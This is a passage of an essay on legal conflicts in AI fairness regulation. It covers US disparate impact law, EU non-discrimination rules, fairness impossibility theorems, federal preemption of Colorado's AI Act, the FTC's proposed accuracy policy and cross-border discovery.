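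In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the firefighters. It held that an employer may take a race-conscious step to avoid disparate-impact liability only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. The pass rates alone were not enough, because the exams were relevant to the job and the city had no strong evidence of an equally valid, less discriminatory alternative.

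*Ricci* is an example of reading two rules so that both can be obeyed. An employer can correct the disparity if it has strong evidence, and otherwise should leave the results alone. The Court added that if someone now sued the city for disparate impact, the city could use the risk of disparate treatment liability as a defence. A Black firefighter did sue, and in 2011 a federal appeals court let the case go ahead despite the ruling. The standard therefore removes the strict conflict in principle, but both sides can still sue an employer over the same exam.

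In *Ricci*, the Court said that employers may consider, before anyone takes a test, how to design it to give people of every race a fair opportunity. By analogy, a developer that compares several hiring models and releases the one with the smallest disparity is in a better legal position than an employer that rejects a model's rankings after seeing who ranked highest. Employers clearly cannot use one technique from the computer science literature, adjusting scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex, because federal law has banned it in employment tests since 1991.

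### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact as far as possible. Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) reports that the Transportation Department withdrew part of its civil rights rules in June 2026. The Education Department followed in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026), and KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a similar final rule from the health department. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission has also abandoned disparate impact cases, arguing that they effectively require companies to make decisions based on race.

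The most important step for AI hiring tools was a 9 June 2026 opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The office called the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for discrimination at work, unconstitutional because they allow liability for effects alone and so push employers towards racial balancing. Knappenberger reports that, in the office's view, disparate impact law covers only practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". Employers would only have to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the EEOC has since asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw the guidelines.

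If the courts agreed with the Justice Department, the conflict would largely disappear, because the disparate impact rule would rarely apply. But the department's opinion doesn't bind them. Congress wrote disparate impact into the employment statute in 1991, and workers can sue without the government's help. In May 2025, a federal judge let applicants over forty bring a nationwide disparate impact claim against Workday, whose software they say screened them out. Many states also have disparate impact laws. An employer would therefore be taking a considerable risk if it stopped testing for bias because federal agencies no longer prioritize it. Those agencies are also now more likely to act against employers that correct for race too openly.

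### Correcting bias under European law

EU law similarly distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination. Indirect discrimination is lawful if the practice pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means, but direct discrimination is much harder to defend. *Samenvatting en handvatten fairness methodes* (2026), a Dutch guide to fairness methods, says that an algorithm discriminates directly if it uses a protected trait such as gender as a variable, and that this is illegal unless a law makes an exception.

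*Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) describes how the dating app Breeze asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether it was allowed to correct suspected indirect discrimination by its matching algorithm. The algorithm chooses the handful of profiles each user sees per day, favouring people who are likely to get a match. Most users were light-skinned, and Breeze assumed that many people prefer partners of their own ethnicity. It therefore suspected that the algorithm was showing dark-skinned users less often, even though the algorithm had no access to photos or to anyone's ethnicity.

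The Institute, whose decisions are advisory, answered in 2023 that Breeze was allowed, and in fact required, to correct the algorithm, since it had offered no justification for the effect. The Institute also said that raising dark-skinned users' chances of a match would not count as positive discrimination, because it would give them a more equal position, not a privileged one. The Dutch body accepted Breeze's own suspicion and told it to act, whereas the American employer in *Ricci* needed strong evidence before it could act on a racial disparity.

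The decision left Breeze with a duty to fix a bias that the GDPR made hard to measure. Van Bekkum notes that Article 10(5) would not have helped, because dating apps are not high-risk systems. Article 4a now helps in such cases. Even in 2023, the two laws did not strictly conflict, because Breeze could have asked its users for consent, which they could refuse more freely than job applicants can. It could also have reduced the advantage of all popular profiles without knowing anyone's ethnicity.

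If a company goes beyond removing a disadvantage and gives members of a group preference, this is called positive action, and EU law limits it tightly. The Court of Justice ruled in 1995 that a German state could not automatically promote women over equally qualified men. Two years later it accepted a similar rule that allowed a man to be chosen instead if his individual circumstances justified it. An algorithm that adds the same bonus to every woman's score looks much more like the first rule.

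Article 4a doesn't change any of this, because it permits a company to process sensitive data but not to treat people differently on the basis of it. In both legal systems, the safest approach is to use group data to test and improve a model, but not to make decisions about individuals.

| Correction | US employment law | EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the model with the smallest disparity before using it | Probably lawful, by analogy with *Ricci* | Lawful, and sometimes required |
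| Throw out results after seeing them by group | Lawful only with a strong basis in evidence | Depends on the case |
| Use a different cut-off for each group | Unlawful for race and sex since 1991 | Direct discrimination unless an exception applies |

### When two measures of fairness cannot both be equal

The obstacles described so far are legal, and a legislature could remove them, but others are mathematical. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that US courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Among people who did not reoffend within two years, the program had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk, but only 23.5% of white defendants. Its maker replied that the scores were fair because defendants with high scores reoffended at about the same rate in both groups.

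Both were describing the same program accurately. Alexandra Chouldechova showed why in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), using three measures and the base rate *p*, the share of a group that actually reoffends:

- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who go on to reoffend.
- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of reoffenders whom the program flags.
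- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom the program flags.

For any group, these are linked by a formula:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

It can be derived in a few steps. The program correctly flags *p* × TPR of the group. For each person it flags correctly, it wrongly flags (1 − PPV)/PPV others. Multiplying the two gives the wrongly flagged share of the whole group, and dividing that by 1 − *p* gives the wrongly flagged share of the non-reoffenders.

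If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV and TPR, their false positive rates must therefore differ, unless the program never flags anyone wrongly. Suppose the PPV and TPR are both 80%, and the base rate is 50% in group A and 20% in group B:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged (TPR 80%) | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged (PPV 80%) | 100 | 40 |
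| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

An innocent person in group A is four times as likely to be flagged as one in group B, although the program is equally reliable in both groups by the other two measures. The program could equalise the false positive rates at 20% by wrongly flagging another 120 people in group B. But then only half of the flags in group B would be correct, compared with 80% in group A, and nobody in group A would be better off.

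Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result in 2016 for programs that give each person a probability. They considered three conditions. A score of 70% should mean a 70% chance of reoffending in every group, reoffenders should get the same average score in every group, and so should non-reoffenders. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect. Even coming close to all three requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect predictions.

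### Does any law require the impossible?

When base rates differ between groups, no imperfect system could satisfy a law that required both equal predictive values and equal error rates. No law in force appears to require both. The American 80% rule is only a rule of thumb, and it compares selection rates. He et al. write that European law sets no uniform numerical threshold, and that a court could find a system discriminatory even if it did well on a particular fairness measure. A court could also accept a disparity as justified.

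The AI Act mostly requires effort instead of a particular result. Providers of high-risk systems must take "appropriate" measures against bias. *It's complicated* discusses a further rule for systems that keep learning after they go on the market, where biased outputs can become later training data. Providers must eliminate that risk or reduce it as far as possible, a standard they can always meet. But because these requirements are flexible, a provider may not know whether it has done enough. InfoJobs had this problem in its trial, where the difficulty of choosing a legally suitable threshold limited the use of the system for automatic alerts.

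Lawmakers who want more certainty might write several fairness measures into law, but the usual methods for resolving conflicts would then be of limited use. A derogation could release a company from one requirement, but it could not make both achievable, so a regulator would have to choose between them. Equal false positive rates matter most where a wrong flag does serious harm, such as keeping someone in jail. Equal predictive values matter more where people act on the score and need it to mean the same thing for everyone.

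A regulator could also allow a limited difference, and use the formula to check that companies can achieve it. In the example, companies can't meet a maximum gap of 5 points between false positive rates while the PPV and TPR are 80%, because the gap is 15 points. If better predictions raised both measures to 95%, the false positive rates would be 5% and 1.25%. They would still differ, but by less than 4 points, which is within the limit.

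The base rates may also be inaccurate. Programs like COMPAS learn from arrests, not crimes, and if the police patrol one group's neighbourhoods more heavily, that group's recorded base rate will be too high. The formula still holds for the recorded figures, but equal predictive values would then mean only that the program predicts arrests equally well for each group.

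## Can a US state require what federal law forbids?

Federal agencies have largely given up policing disparate impact, but they can't stop a state from making its own rules about it. Colorado did so for AI in 2024. The federal government has since challenged the Colorado law with an executive order, a lawsuit and a new interpretation of consumer protection law. It argues in part that a company may be unable to obey both Colorado law and federal law.

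The US Constitution makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", so federal law preempts a state law that conflicts with it. Determining when the two conflict is harder, and the Supreme Court's most useful guidance comes from lawsuits about prescription drugs.

### Four kinds of preemption

Preemption is express when Congress writes it into a statute. For example, the federal law on cigarette warnings generally bars states from imposing health requirements on the advertising of properly labelled cigarettes.

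Field preemption applies when Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that states may not regulate it too. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that made it a crime for immigrants to fail to carry their federal registration papers. Federal law already required them to carry the papers, so they could comply with both laws, but the Court held that Congress had taken over the whole field of registration.

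Impossibility preemption is the form of preemption closest to a strict conflict. California once banned the sale of avocados with less than 8% oil, while federal rules let Florida growers pick theirs by date, size and weight. Some of the Florida fruit had too little oil to be sold in California. The growers sued, but in 1963 the Supreme Court held that they could obey both sets of rules by leaving the fruit on the tree longer.

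Obstacle preemption is broader. It applies when a company could obey both laws but the state law would frustrate the purpose of the federal one. In the 1980s, federal regulators let carmakers choose between airbags and other automatic restraints because they wanted a mix of devices on the road. A driver injured in a 1987 Honda argued that state law had required an airbag. Honda could have fitted one without breaking any federal rule, but in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) the Court held by 5–4 that a state duty to fit one would defeat the federal plan.

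Obstacle preemption, like Hill's wide definition of conflict, could cover almost any two laws. Courts narrow it somewhat by presuming that Congress did not mean to displace state law in areas states have traditionally regulated, such as consumer protection.

### How strict is "impossible"?

Diana Levine, a Vermont musician, lost her forearm after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug in a way that let it reach an artery. A jury found that the manufacturer, Wyeth, should have given a stronger warning about this method. Wyeth argued that it could not change a label that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court disagreed, because an FDA regulation let manufacturers strengthen a warning first and get approval afterwards. The Court called impossibility "a demanding defense" and said Wyeth needed "clear evidence" that the FDA would have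 rejected the change.

The Court reached the opposite result in *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), although the patients made much the same complaint, that the makers of a generic drug had not warned strongly enough about a disorder that causes uncontrollable movements. Federal law requires a generic drug to carry the same label as the brand-name original, so the makers could not strengthen the warning themselves. They could have asked the FDA to get the original label changed. The Court held 5–4 that this possibility did not matter, because the test is whether a company can do what state law requires without a federal agency's help.

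The last of these cases, *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013), concerned withdrawing a drug from the market. Karen Bartlett took a generic painkiller, lost most of the outer layer of her skin and became nearly blind. A New Hampshire jury awarded her $21 million after finding the drug unreasonably dangerous. The manufacturer could not change the drug's composition or label, but a federal appeals court upheld the award, reasoning that the company could have obeyed both state and federal law by not selling the drug.

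The Supreme Court reversed this decision, again by 5–4. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that a company trying to satisfy both laws "is not required to cease acting altogether". Otherwise impossibility preemption would be "all but meaningless", since a company can avoid nearly any conflict by leaving the market.

| Case | What state law required | What the company could do by itself | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
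| *Wyeth* | A stronger warning | Strengthen the warning and seek approval afterwards | State law stands |
| *PLIVA* | A stronger warning | Ask the FDA for help | Federal law preempts |
| *Bartlett* | A safer drug or a stronger warning | Stop selling | Federal law preempts |

In terms of the set test, *Bartlett* removes "offer nothing" from the options before anyone checks whether an option satisfies every rule. Justice Stephen Breyer argued in dissent that obeying both laws was not literally impossible, since the company could leave the state or pay the damages. He was right about the literal meaning, but he added that a state law that leaves a company only those choices may still be an obstacle to the federal law, so even he did not treat withdrawal as a complete answer.

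Under the ruling, a company does not have to leave the market to comply with both laws, but it may have to change how it does business there. An AI developer that wants to use this defence has to show that it could not comply with both laws on its own while continuing to offer its system.

### The first Colorado law and the executive order

Colorado enacted Senate Bill 24-205 (SB 24-205) in May 2024. It covered "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide on mortgages, student admissions or jobs, and required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". The term included unintended effects on a protected group, but not the use of AI to widen a pool of applicants in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". Lawmakers later postponed the starting date from February to 30 June 2026.

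In Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025, President Trump warned that the law could "force AI models to produce false results". An executive order instructs federal agencies and cannot override a state statute, so this one told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and two presidential advisers to draft legislation that would preempt them. According to Moriarty (2026), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had 90 days to explain when its own statute preempts state laws that require changes to "the truthful outputs of AI models".

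### xAI's lawsuit

On 9 April 2026 xAI, which was already suing California over its training data law, sued Colorado's attorney general. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's online record of the case, *xAI v. Weiser*, lists six constitutional claims, none based on a conflicting federal statute.

xAI's main claim is that the law violates its right to free speech. It says that complying would require changing its training data or retraining its model to counter a perceived bias, and that either change would alter what the model expresses. PPC Land quotes xAI as arguing that Colorado may not make it speak the state's "own preferred messages". That argument is easier to accept for a chatbot's answer about history than for a score that a bank uses to refuse a mortgage. xAI also says that the law burdens trade between states. This claim has looked weaker since 2023, when the Supreme Court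 let California ban pork from closely confined pigs even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states.

The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April. It relied on the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, which restricts how governments may treat people by race or sex. The Justice Department (2026) argued that SB 24-205 breached this guarantee by making companies prevent unintentional disparities and by exempting discrimination that promotes diversity. On the first point, the department argues in its complaint that deployers have to monitor their systems' results, that some disparity will always appear, and that a deployer that fears liability will adjust the system until the disparity goes away. It concludes that the law "coerces deployers to engage in demographic-conscious use of AI".

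The word "coerces" is the weak point in the department's argument, because a company can often reduce a disparity without treating anyone differently by race, for example by dropping a factor that predicts little except ethnicity. Colorado's law also required only reasonable care, not equal outcomes. In 2015 the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims under federal housing law, but warned that they would raise constitutional problems if they pushed companies into using quotas. The department therefore has a serious argument if Colorado enforces its law by looking at outcomes, but a much weaker one if the state looks at the precautions a company took.

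The argument about the exemption is stronger because the state itself chose to treat discrimination more leniently when it serves certain aims, and courts look very strictly at racial distinctions drawn by a government. Still, no company had to use the exemption. A court could also strike it down and leave the rest of the law in place.

The Fourteenth Amendment binds Colorado, not xAI, so neither argument shows that xAI faces conflicting duties. If Colorado's law violates the amendment, the law is void and xAI has only federal law to obey. If the law is valid, equal protection gives xAI no competing duty.

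### The pause and the replacement law

Colorado, xAI and the Justice Department jointly asked the court to suspend the case, and on 27 April Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed. Under his order, xAI must request an injunction within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules for the law. Colorado may not investigate or punish any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on the injunction request.

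Suppose Colorado adopts its rules on 15 January 2027. xAI would have until 12 February to file. If the court then ruled on 1 May, the protected period would end on 15 May. Colorado could act only on violations from 16 May onwards, so the order gives companies an amnesty for the protected period rather than just delaying enforcement.

Accounts of the order's reach differ. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* says that the state agreed not to enforce the law against xAI. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that nobody would face enforcement. The order's wording supports the second reading, since it forbids enforcement without specifying against whom. A cautious company other than xAI might still prefer not to rely on that reading.

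The order also covers any replacement that Colorado enacted in the same legislative session. Weeks later, on 14 May, the state repealed SB 24-205 and replaced it with SB 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The new law focuses less on the technology and more on its effects on people, as PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) explains. xAI will probably have to rewrite its complaint, which challenges definitions in the repealed statute, and the order allows for this.

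Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the attorney general would hold a hearing on the proposed rules on 26 October. By 16 November, the court record showed no request for an injunction, and the only new entry since April concerned a lawyer leaving the case. So SB 26-189 will probably take effect in January while the state is still unable to enforce it.

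### The FTC's theory

The FTC enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". On 1 July 2026, more than three months after the president's deadline, the FTC proposed a policy statement on what it calls the suppression of accuracy in AI systems. Both FTC commissioners voted for it.

The FTC argues that an AI company misleads its customers if it secretly steers its system towards some goal other than giving the best output that technology and resources allow. In the FTC's view, companies represent "explicitly and implicitly" that their systems aim for such output when they advertise them as reliable helpers, with slogans such as "Like an expert in your pocket". It says consumers believe these claims, and cites one developer's finding that users accept answers without checking them more than 90% of the time. Its example of deception is a model trained to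 distort the answer to a factual question to correct "historical injustices". A model's accidental errors, known as hallucinations, do not count as deception, because the company did not design the system to make them.

A company's motive has never been a defence to deception, so wanting to comply with a state law such as Colorado's is no defence either. The FTC concedes that its statute does not expressly preempt state law. But it concludes, in a passage quoted by the law firm Reed Smith, that a state law which "requires an AI firm to deceive its consumers" obviously conflicts with the purpose of Section 5.

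*Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) points out that the FTC took most of its example from SB 24-205, which Colorado had already repealed. *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) explains that the FTC has a similar concern about the replacement, SB 26-189, which may make AI companies liable for discrimination that results from their customers' use of a product. A developer facing that risk might quietly alter its model for everyone.

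### Can a company obey both Colorado and the FTC?

Under the proposal, a company may avoid deceiving anyone by making "truthful, non-misleading representations about the aims of its model", according to a passage reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The disclosure must be prominent and persistent, so a line buried in the terms of service is not enough.

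Suppose, for the sake of argument, that a state law really does require a developer to alter the rankings that its hiring tool produces. The developer has three options if it stays in the market:

| What the developer does | State law | Section 5, as the FTC reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the rankings alone | breach | complies |
| Alters them and tells nobody | complies | breach |
| Alters them and says so prominently | complies | complies |

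Because of the last option, the two laws do not strictly conflict. The developer could put a notice above every ranking saying that the tool adjusts its results to reduce disparities between groups. The tool would stay on sale, unlike under the escape that the Court rejected in *Bartlett*. The developer would also need no federal permission to publish the notice, which distinguishes it from the generic drug makers' letter to the FDA in *PLIVA*. Steptoe, another law firm, also concludes from the proposal that such a notice is a way to comply with both laws.

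To create a strict conflict, a state would have to require the alteration and also forbid the developer to mention it. Nobody has identified a state law that does this. Colorado's original law included disclosure duties, and xAI also objects to those as compelled speech.

*Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) argues that a company deceives people when its product doesn't match what it told them, so it can cure the problem by changing what it tells them. Sayyed ran the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021 and supports several parts of the proposal, so his criticism is harder to dismiss as a defence of Colorado.

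The FTC could fall back on obstacle preemption. Arnold & Porter suggests it could argue that state laws pressure developers to alter outputs in ways they will find hard to disclose fully. This argument has some merit. A developer may sell its model to a software firm, which adapts it and sells a hiring tool to an employer, which uses it on applicants. It is unclear which company has to disclose the alterations to whom, or whether saying the system is "designed to comply with anti-discrimination law" would be enough.

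But these difficulties amount only to a tension. Sayyed replies that a burdensome disclosure is not enough to count as an obstacle. *Geier* is also a poor precedent for the FTC, because the state duty in that case would have undone a detailed plan that the federal regulator had adopted in a binding rule. Section 5 contains no plan for how AI models should treat different groups of people. Executive Order 14365 sets out a policy of having few state rules, but the Supreme Court held in *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020) that the Constitution gives priority to federal laws, not to the enforcement preferences of federal officials.

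A prominent notice that the tool adjusts applicants' scores by race could create a different legal problem for an employer, because it would be close to an admission of disparate treatment. A state law that required such adjustments would strictly conflict with the federal ban on them in employment tests, and a court could set it aside without relying on the FTC's theory. Colorado's duty of reasonable care did not require them.

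### Does any state law require deception?

The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) wrote to the FTC on behalf of 20 states, including Colorado, and the District of Columbia. The attorneys general say the FTC never explains how preventing discrimination makes a model less accurate, and that no state law has created the impossible choice the FTC describes. Moriarty likewise denies that Colorado's law required ideological bias. According to EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), complying with a state AI law is not deceptive.

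The attorneys general add that most customers expect a product to obey the law. An employer that buys a hiring tool presumably doesn't want one that will get it sued. If so, a developer that removes an unlawful bias is giving the customer what it expected and may have nothing to disclose.

The FTC's best reply is that if a developer alters one national model to comply with Colorado's law, an employer in a state with no such law also gets the altered version and may not know it. This is a fair argument for giving notice or making a separate version for Colorado, but it does not show that Colorado requires anyone to keep the change secret.

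The FTC also has little evidence that companies secretly distort facts. Sayyed notes that it relies mainly on one news report about remarks by an employee of the AI company Anthropic. He writes that the FTC makes advertisers prove their claims and should hold itself to a similar standard.

### What does "accurate" mean?

The proposal assumes that a model has a natural, accurate output that a developer then distorts. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) object that no such baseline exists, and ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) makes the same objection. Developers choose the training data and then train the model further to behave as they want, so every output reflects somebody's choices.

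Even where a right answer exists, accuracy depends on what the system is meant to predict. Suppose 50 men and 50 women applied to a company, and 20 of each would have done the job well. The managers hired all 20 good men and 10 other men, but only 10 of the good women. A developer trains a hiring tool on these decisions.

| Tool | Agrees with the managers | Correct about who would do well |
|---|---|---|
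| Copies the managers exactly | 100% | 80% |
| Adjusted to pick the 20 good men and 20 good women | 80% | 100% |

The adjustment lowers accuracy by 20 points on one measure and raises it by 20 on the other. Real adjustments are rarely this successful, and some make predictions worse. But a court could not tell whether an adjustment had improved accuracy or reduced it until someone defined the target, and the FTC's proposal doesn't define it.

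Many requests have no target. Sayyed's examples are advice about a marriage and a draft of a persuasive essay. He would limit the policy to things someone can check, such as whether a system consulted the sources it was supposed to.

The FTC can answer that it doesn't need a definition of truth, because its test is what users asked for and expected. It accepts that systems often pursue several goals at once and that consumers usually expect this. The argument about expectations is better than the one about accuracy, but the FTC then has to prove what consumers expect. The figure about users who do not check answers shows only that they trust the system, and they might trust it while expecting it to balance accuracy against safety and the law.

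### Free speech and selective enforcement

Critics also say the FTC applies its principle selectively. Its examples of hidden goals include equity, avoiding disparate impact and "left-wing ideology", while a footnote exempts cybersecurity limits and refusals to produce certain unlawful content. Yet a user whose request the model refuses also doesn't get what they asked for. The attorneys general mention safeguards against helping to build weapons of mass destruction. Most large developers use such safeguards, and nobody calls them deceptive. The FTC might reply that users expect these safeguards because companies publish them, but then a company could protect its anti-bias measures by publishing those too.

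Selectivity matters under the First Amendment because a government may not favour one viewpoint over another. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's choices about what to show users as expression, and said that the government may not rebalance private speech. The Court left open whether the same applies to the design of AI models. The ACLU (2026), among others, raises the free speech objection. Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to answer that it is targeting misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect.

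That answer probably works for a false advertisement, but it works less well if the FTC tells a company how to describe its own model. The lenient test for factual and uncontroversial disclosures would not cover a notice such as "this model puts ideology before accuracy". Sayyed thinks a safe harbour for plain factual notices would solve the problem. It would also still let a company obey both laws by describing its aims in its own words.

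If a court accepts xAI's argument that changing a model's outputs alters protected speech, it will be harder for Colorado to require such changes and for the FTC to punish them.

### What force does a policy statement have?

An agency's policy statement tells the public how it plans to enforce the law. It does not bind companies or courts, and it cannot displace a state statute. The attorneys general stress that an agency can preempt state law only if Congress has given it the power to do so. In *Wyeth*, the FDA had also announced that its rules preempted state law, but it did so in the preamble to a regulation without asking for public comment on preemption, and the Supreme Court gave the announcement no weight. The FTC did ask for comments on its proposal, but courts stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of statutes in 2024.

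Section 5 is an act of Congress, so it would itself preempt any state law that required deception, even if the FTC's statement has no legal force. But a judge will have to decide whether a state law does require deception, and the statement will not help much with that. A company could raise the issue if Colorado ever sued it. Sayyed writes that the FTC would have to go through formal rulemaking, with hearings and evidence, to create a binding national rule.

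Even so, companies have reason to take the proposal seriously. The FTC can investigate them whether or not its view of preemption is right, and the law firm Spencer Fane warns clients that following a state law will not protect them. The FTC's position on that last point is well supported. Even Sayyed, who wants the preemption passage deleted, would replace it with a sentence saying that compliance with state law is no protection. An AI company that could have published a notice cannot claim, as the Italian match manufacturers did, that the law left it no choice.

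The official record still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal at the end of August 2026, a month after comments closed. The FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version since.

### Bills in Congress

Congress could settle the matter with an express preemption clause. A covered state law would then give way even if companies could easily obey both it and federal law, and no court would have to decide whether a notice is prominent enough. Lawyers would instead argue about which state laws the clause covers. For example, a ban on state laws "regulating AI" might or might not cover an ordinary employment law that a worker uses to sue over a hiring tool.

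Several attempts to block state AI regulation have failed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a ten-year ban on such regulation from a budget bill. The White House published a legislative framework in March 2026, which the law firm Barnes & Thornburg sees as part of the same campaign as the Colorado intervention.

Two drafts from 2026 combine preemption with federal rules. In June Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a House bill that would preempt state AI laws for three years. The bill would also write existing federal AI programmes into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A time limit reduces the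 risk of a permanent gap in protection, but companies would have to prepare for state laws that might return.

The Senate draft goes further, both in overriding state law and in regulating AI companies. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a plan from September that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. These are two of many proposals. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers.

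Any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses, because a new Congress begins that day. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, written after the November midterm elections, Smith (2026) thought the new Congress could produce a federal standard but would not end the patchwork of state laws.

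## What happens when two countries' rules contradict each other?

Congress could end the dispute over Colorado's law with one statute, but no legislature has authority over the United States, the European Union and China. The maxims for ranking laws don't help either, since they work only within one legal system. An American judge applies American law and treats Chinese law as a fact that somebody has to prove, while a Chinese judge does the reverse. Both judges can rule correctly under their own law and still give a company incompatible orders.

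Judges can offer comity, the respect a court gives to another country's law when deciding whether to order conduct that this law forbids. Comity occasionally decides a whole case. When American buyers sued Chinese makers of vitamin C for fixing prices, the makers argued that Chinese law required it. In 2021 a federal appeals court agreed and threw out a judgment of about $147 million. Comity has helped much less when companies are ordered to hand over data.

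### The Aérospatiale factors

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. An AI company may have to produce training data, source code or chat logs, wherever it keeps them. In many other countries, judges gather the evidence, and some countries forbid people to collect it for foreign lawsuits.

Two French aircraft makers relied on such a ban after one of their planes crashed in Iowa in 1980. The injured sued and asked for documents. A French statute made it a crime to supply commercial or technical documents for foreign proceedings except through a treaty, so the companies wanted the plaintiffs to use the Hague Evidence Convention, under which an American court asks the French authorities to collect the evidence. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the Supreme Court held that the convention is optional and that the French ban did not stop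 an American court from ordering disclosure. But the judge should first weigh the interests involved. Most courts use five factors that the Supreme Court quoted in a footnote:

1. how important the documents are to the lawsuit;
2. how specific the request is;
3. whether the information originated in the United States;
4. whether the party could get it another way;
5. how the interests of the United States compare with those of the other country.

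Suppose a publisher sues a Chinese AI developer in California for copying its articles, and asks which of them are in the training data stored in Shanghai. That information is central to the case and the request is narrow, but the information originated in China, which favours the developer. The publisher could try a treaty request, but that might take a long time and end in refusal. The fifth factor, the competing national interests, weighs American copyright enforcement against Chinese data security. A judge would probably order the developer to answer. The developer could more easily resist a request for the entire training set.

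The Supreme Court declined to say how much weight each factor carries, and lower courts disagree on which factors to use. *Courts Increasingly Demand That Businesses Break the Law* (Sant, 2019) reports that the Fifth Circuit uses three factors and gives more attention to foreign sovereignty. The Second Circuit uses four, including hardship and good faith, and the Ninth Circuit uses seven. A company's chances therefore depend partly on where the other side sues.

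### How often do American courts override a foreign ban?

Sant, a lawyer who has written several critiques of the practice, found 70 cases in which courts applied the five factors to a request that would break foreign law if fulfilled. The table shows how often judges thought each factor favoured disclosure, excluding cases where they considered it neutral.

| Factor | Favoured disclosure |
|---|---|
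| Importance | 64 of 69 (93%) |
| Specificity | 65 of 69 (94%) |
| Origin in the United States | 11% |
| No good alternative | 57 of 69 (83%) |
| American interests outweigh foreign ones | 52 of 64 (81%) |

These figures suggest that a foreign ban is a weak defence. However, they count judges' views on individual factors rather than final orders, so they don't show what share of requests succeeded.

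Sant attributes the pattern to bias in favour of American procedure, and points out that the only objective factor, the documents' origin, shows the opposite pattern. That contrast proves little, because parties mostly invoke a foreign ban for documents kept abroad. Lawyers also tend to avoid requests they expect to lose, so even neutral judges might produce lopsided figures. The judges' reasoning is better evidence of bias. Some considered only whether documents were relevant, although the test is whether they are important. One court rejected the Hague Convention process partly because it could take six weeks to begin.

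Contradictory rules can harm third parties. In a lawsuit over counterfeit goods, a court ordered a Malaysian bank, which was not a party, to produce customers' records. Malaysian law punished such disclosure with up to three years in prison. The bank refused, and the court fined it $10,000 a day. The bank paid the plaintiff $250,000 to settle, and the plaintiff never got the records.

A company that disobeys a court order to disclose information can still argue against being punished. Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Transnational Discovery* explains that the court must decide separately what sanction to impose. In 1958 the US Supreme Court reversed the dismissal of a Swiss company's lawsuit over bank records that Swiss law prevented it from producing, calling the fear of prosecution "a weighty excuse". A company that has honestly tried to get permission to disclose can therefore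 hope for a milder penalty. ArentFox Schiff's *Foreign Blocking Statutes and Cross-Border Discovery* describes a Delaware case against the French media group Vivendi in which the court gave the defendants a limited time to try to comply with the French statute before they risked sanctions.

### China's approval requirement

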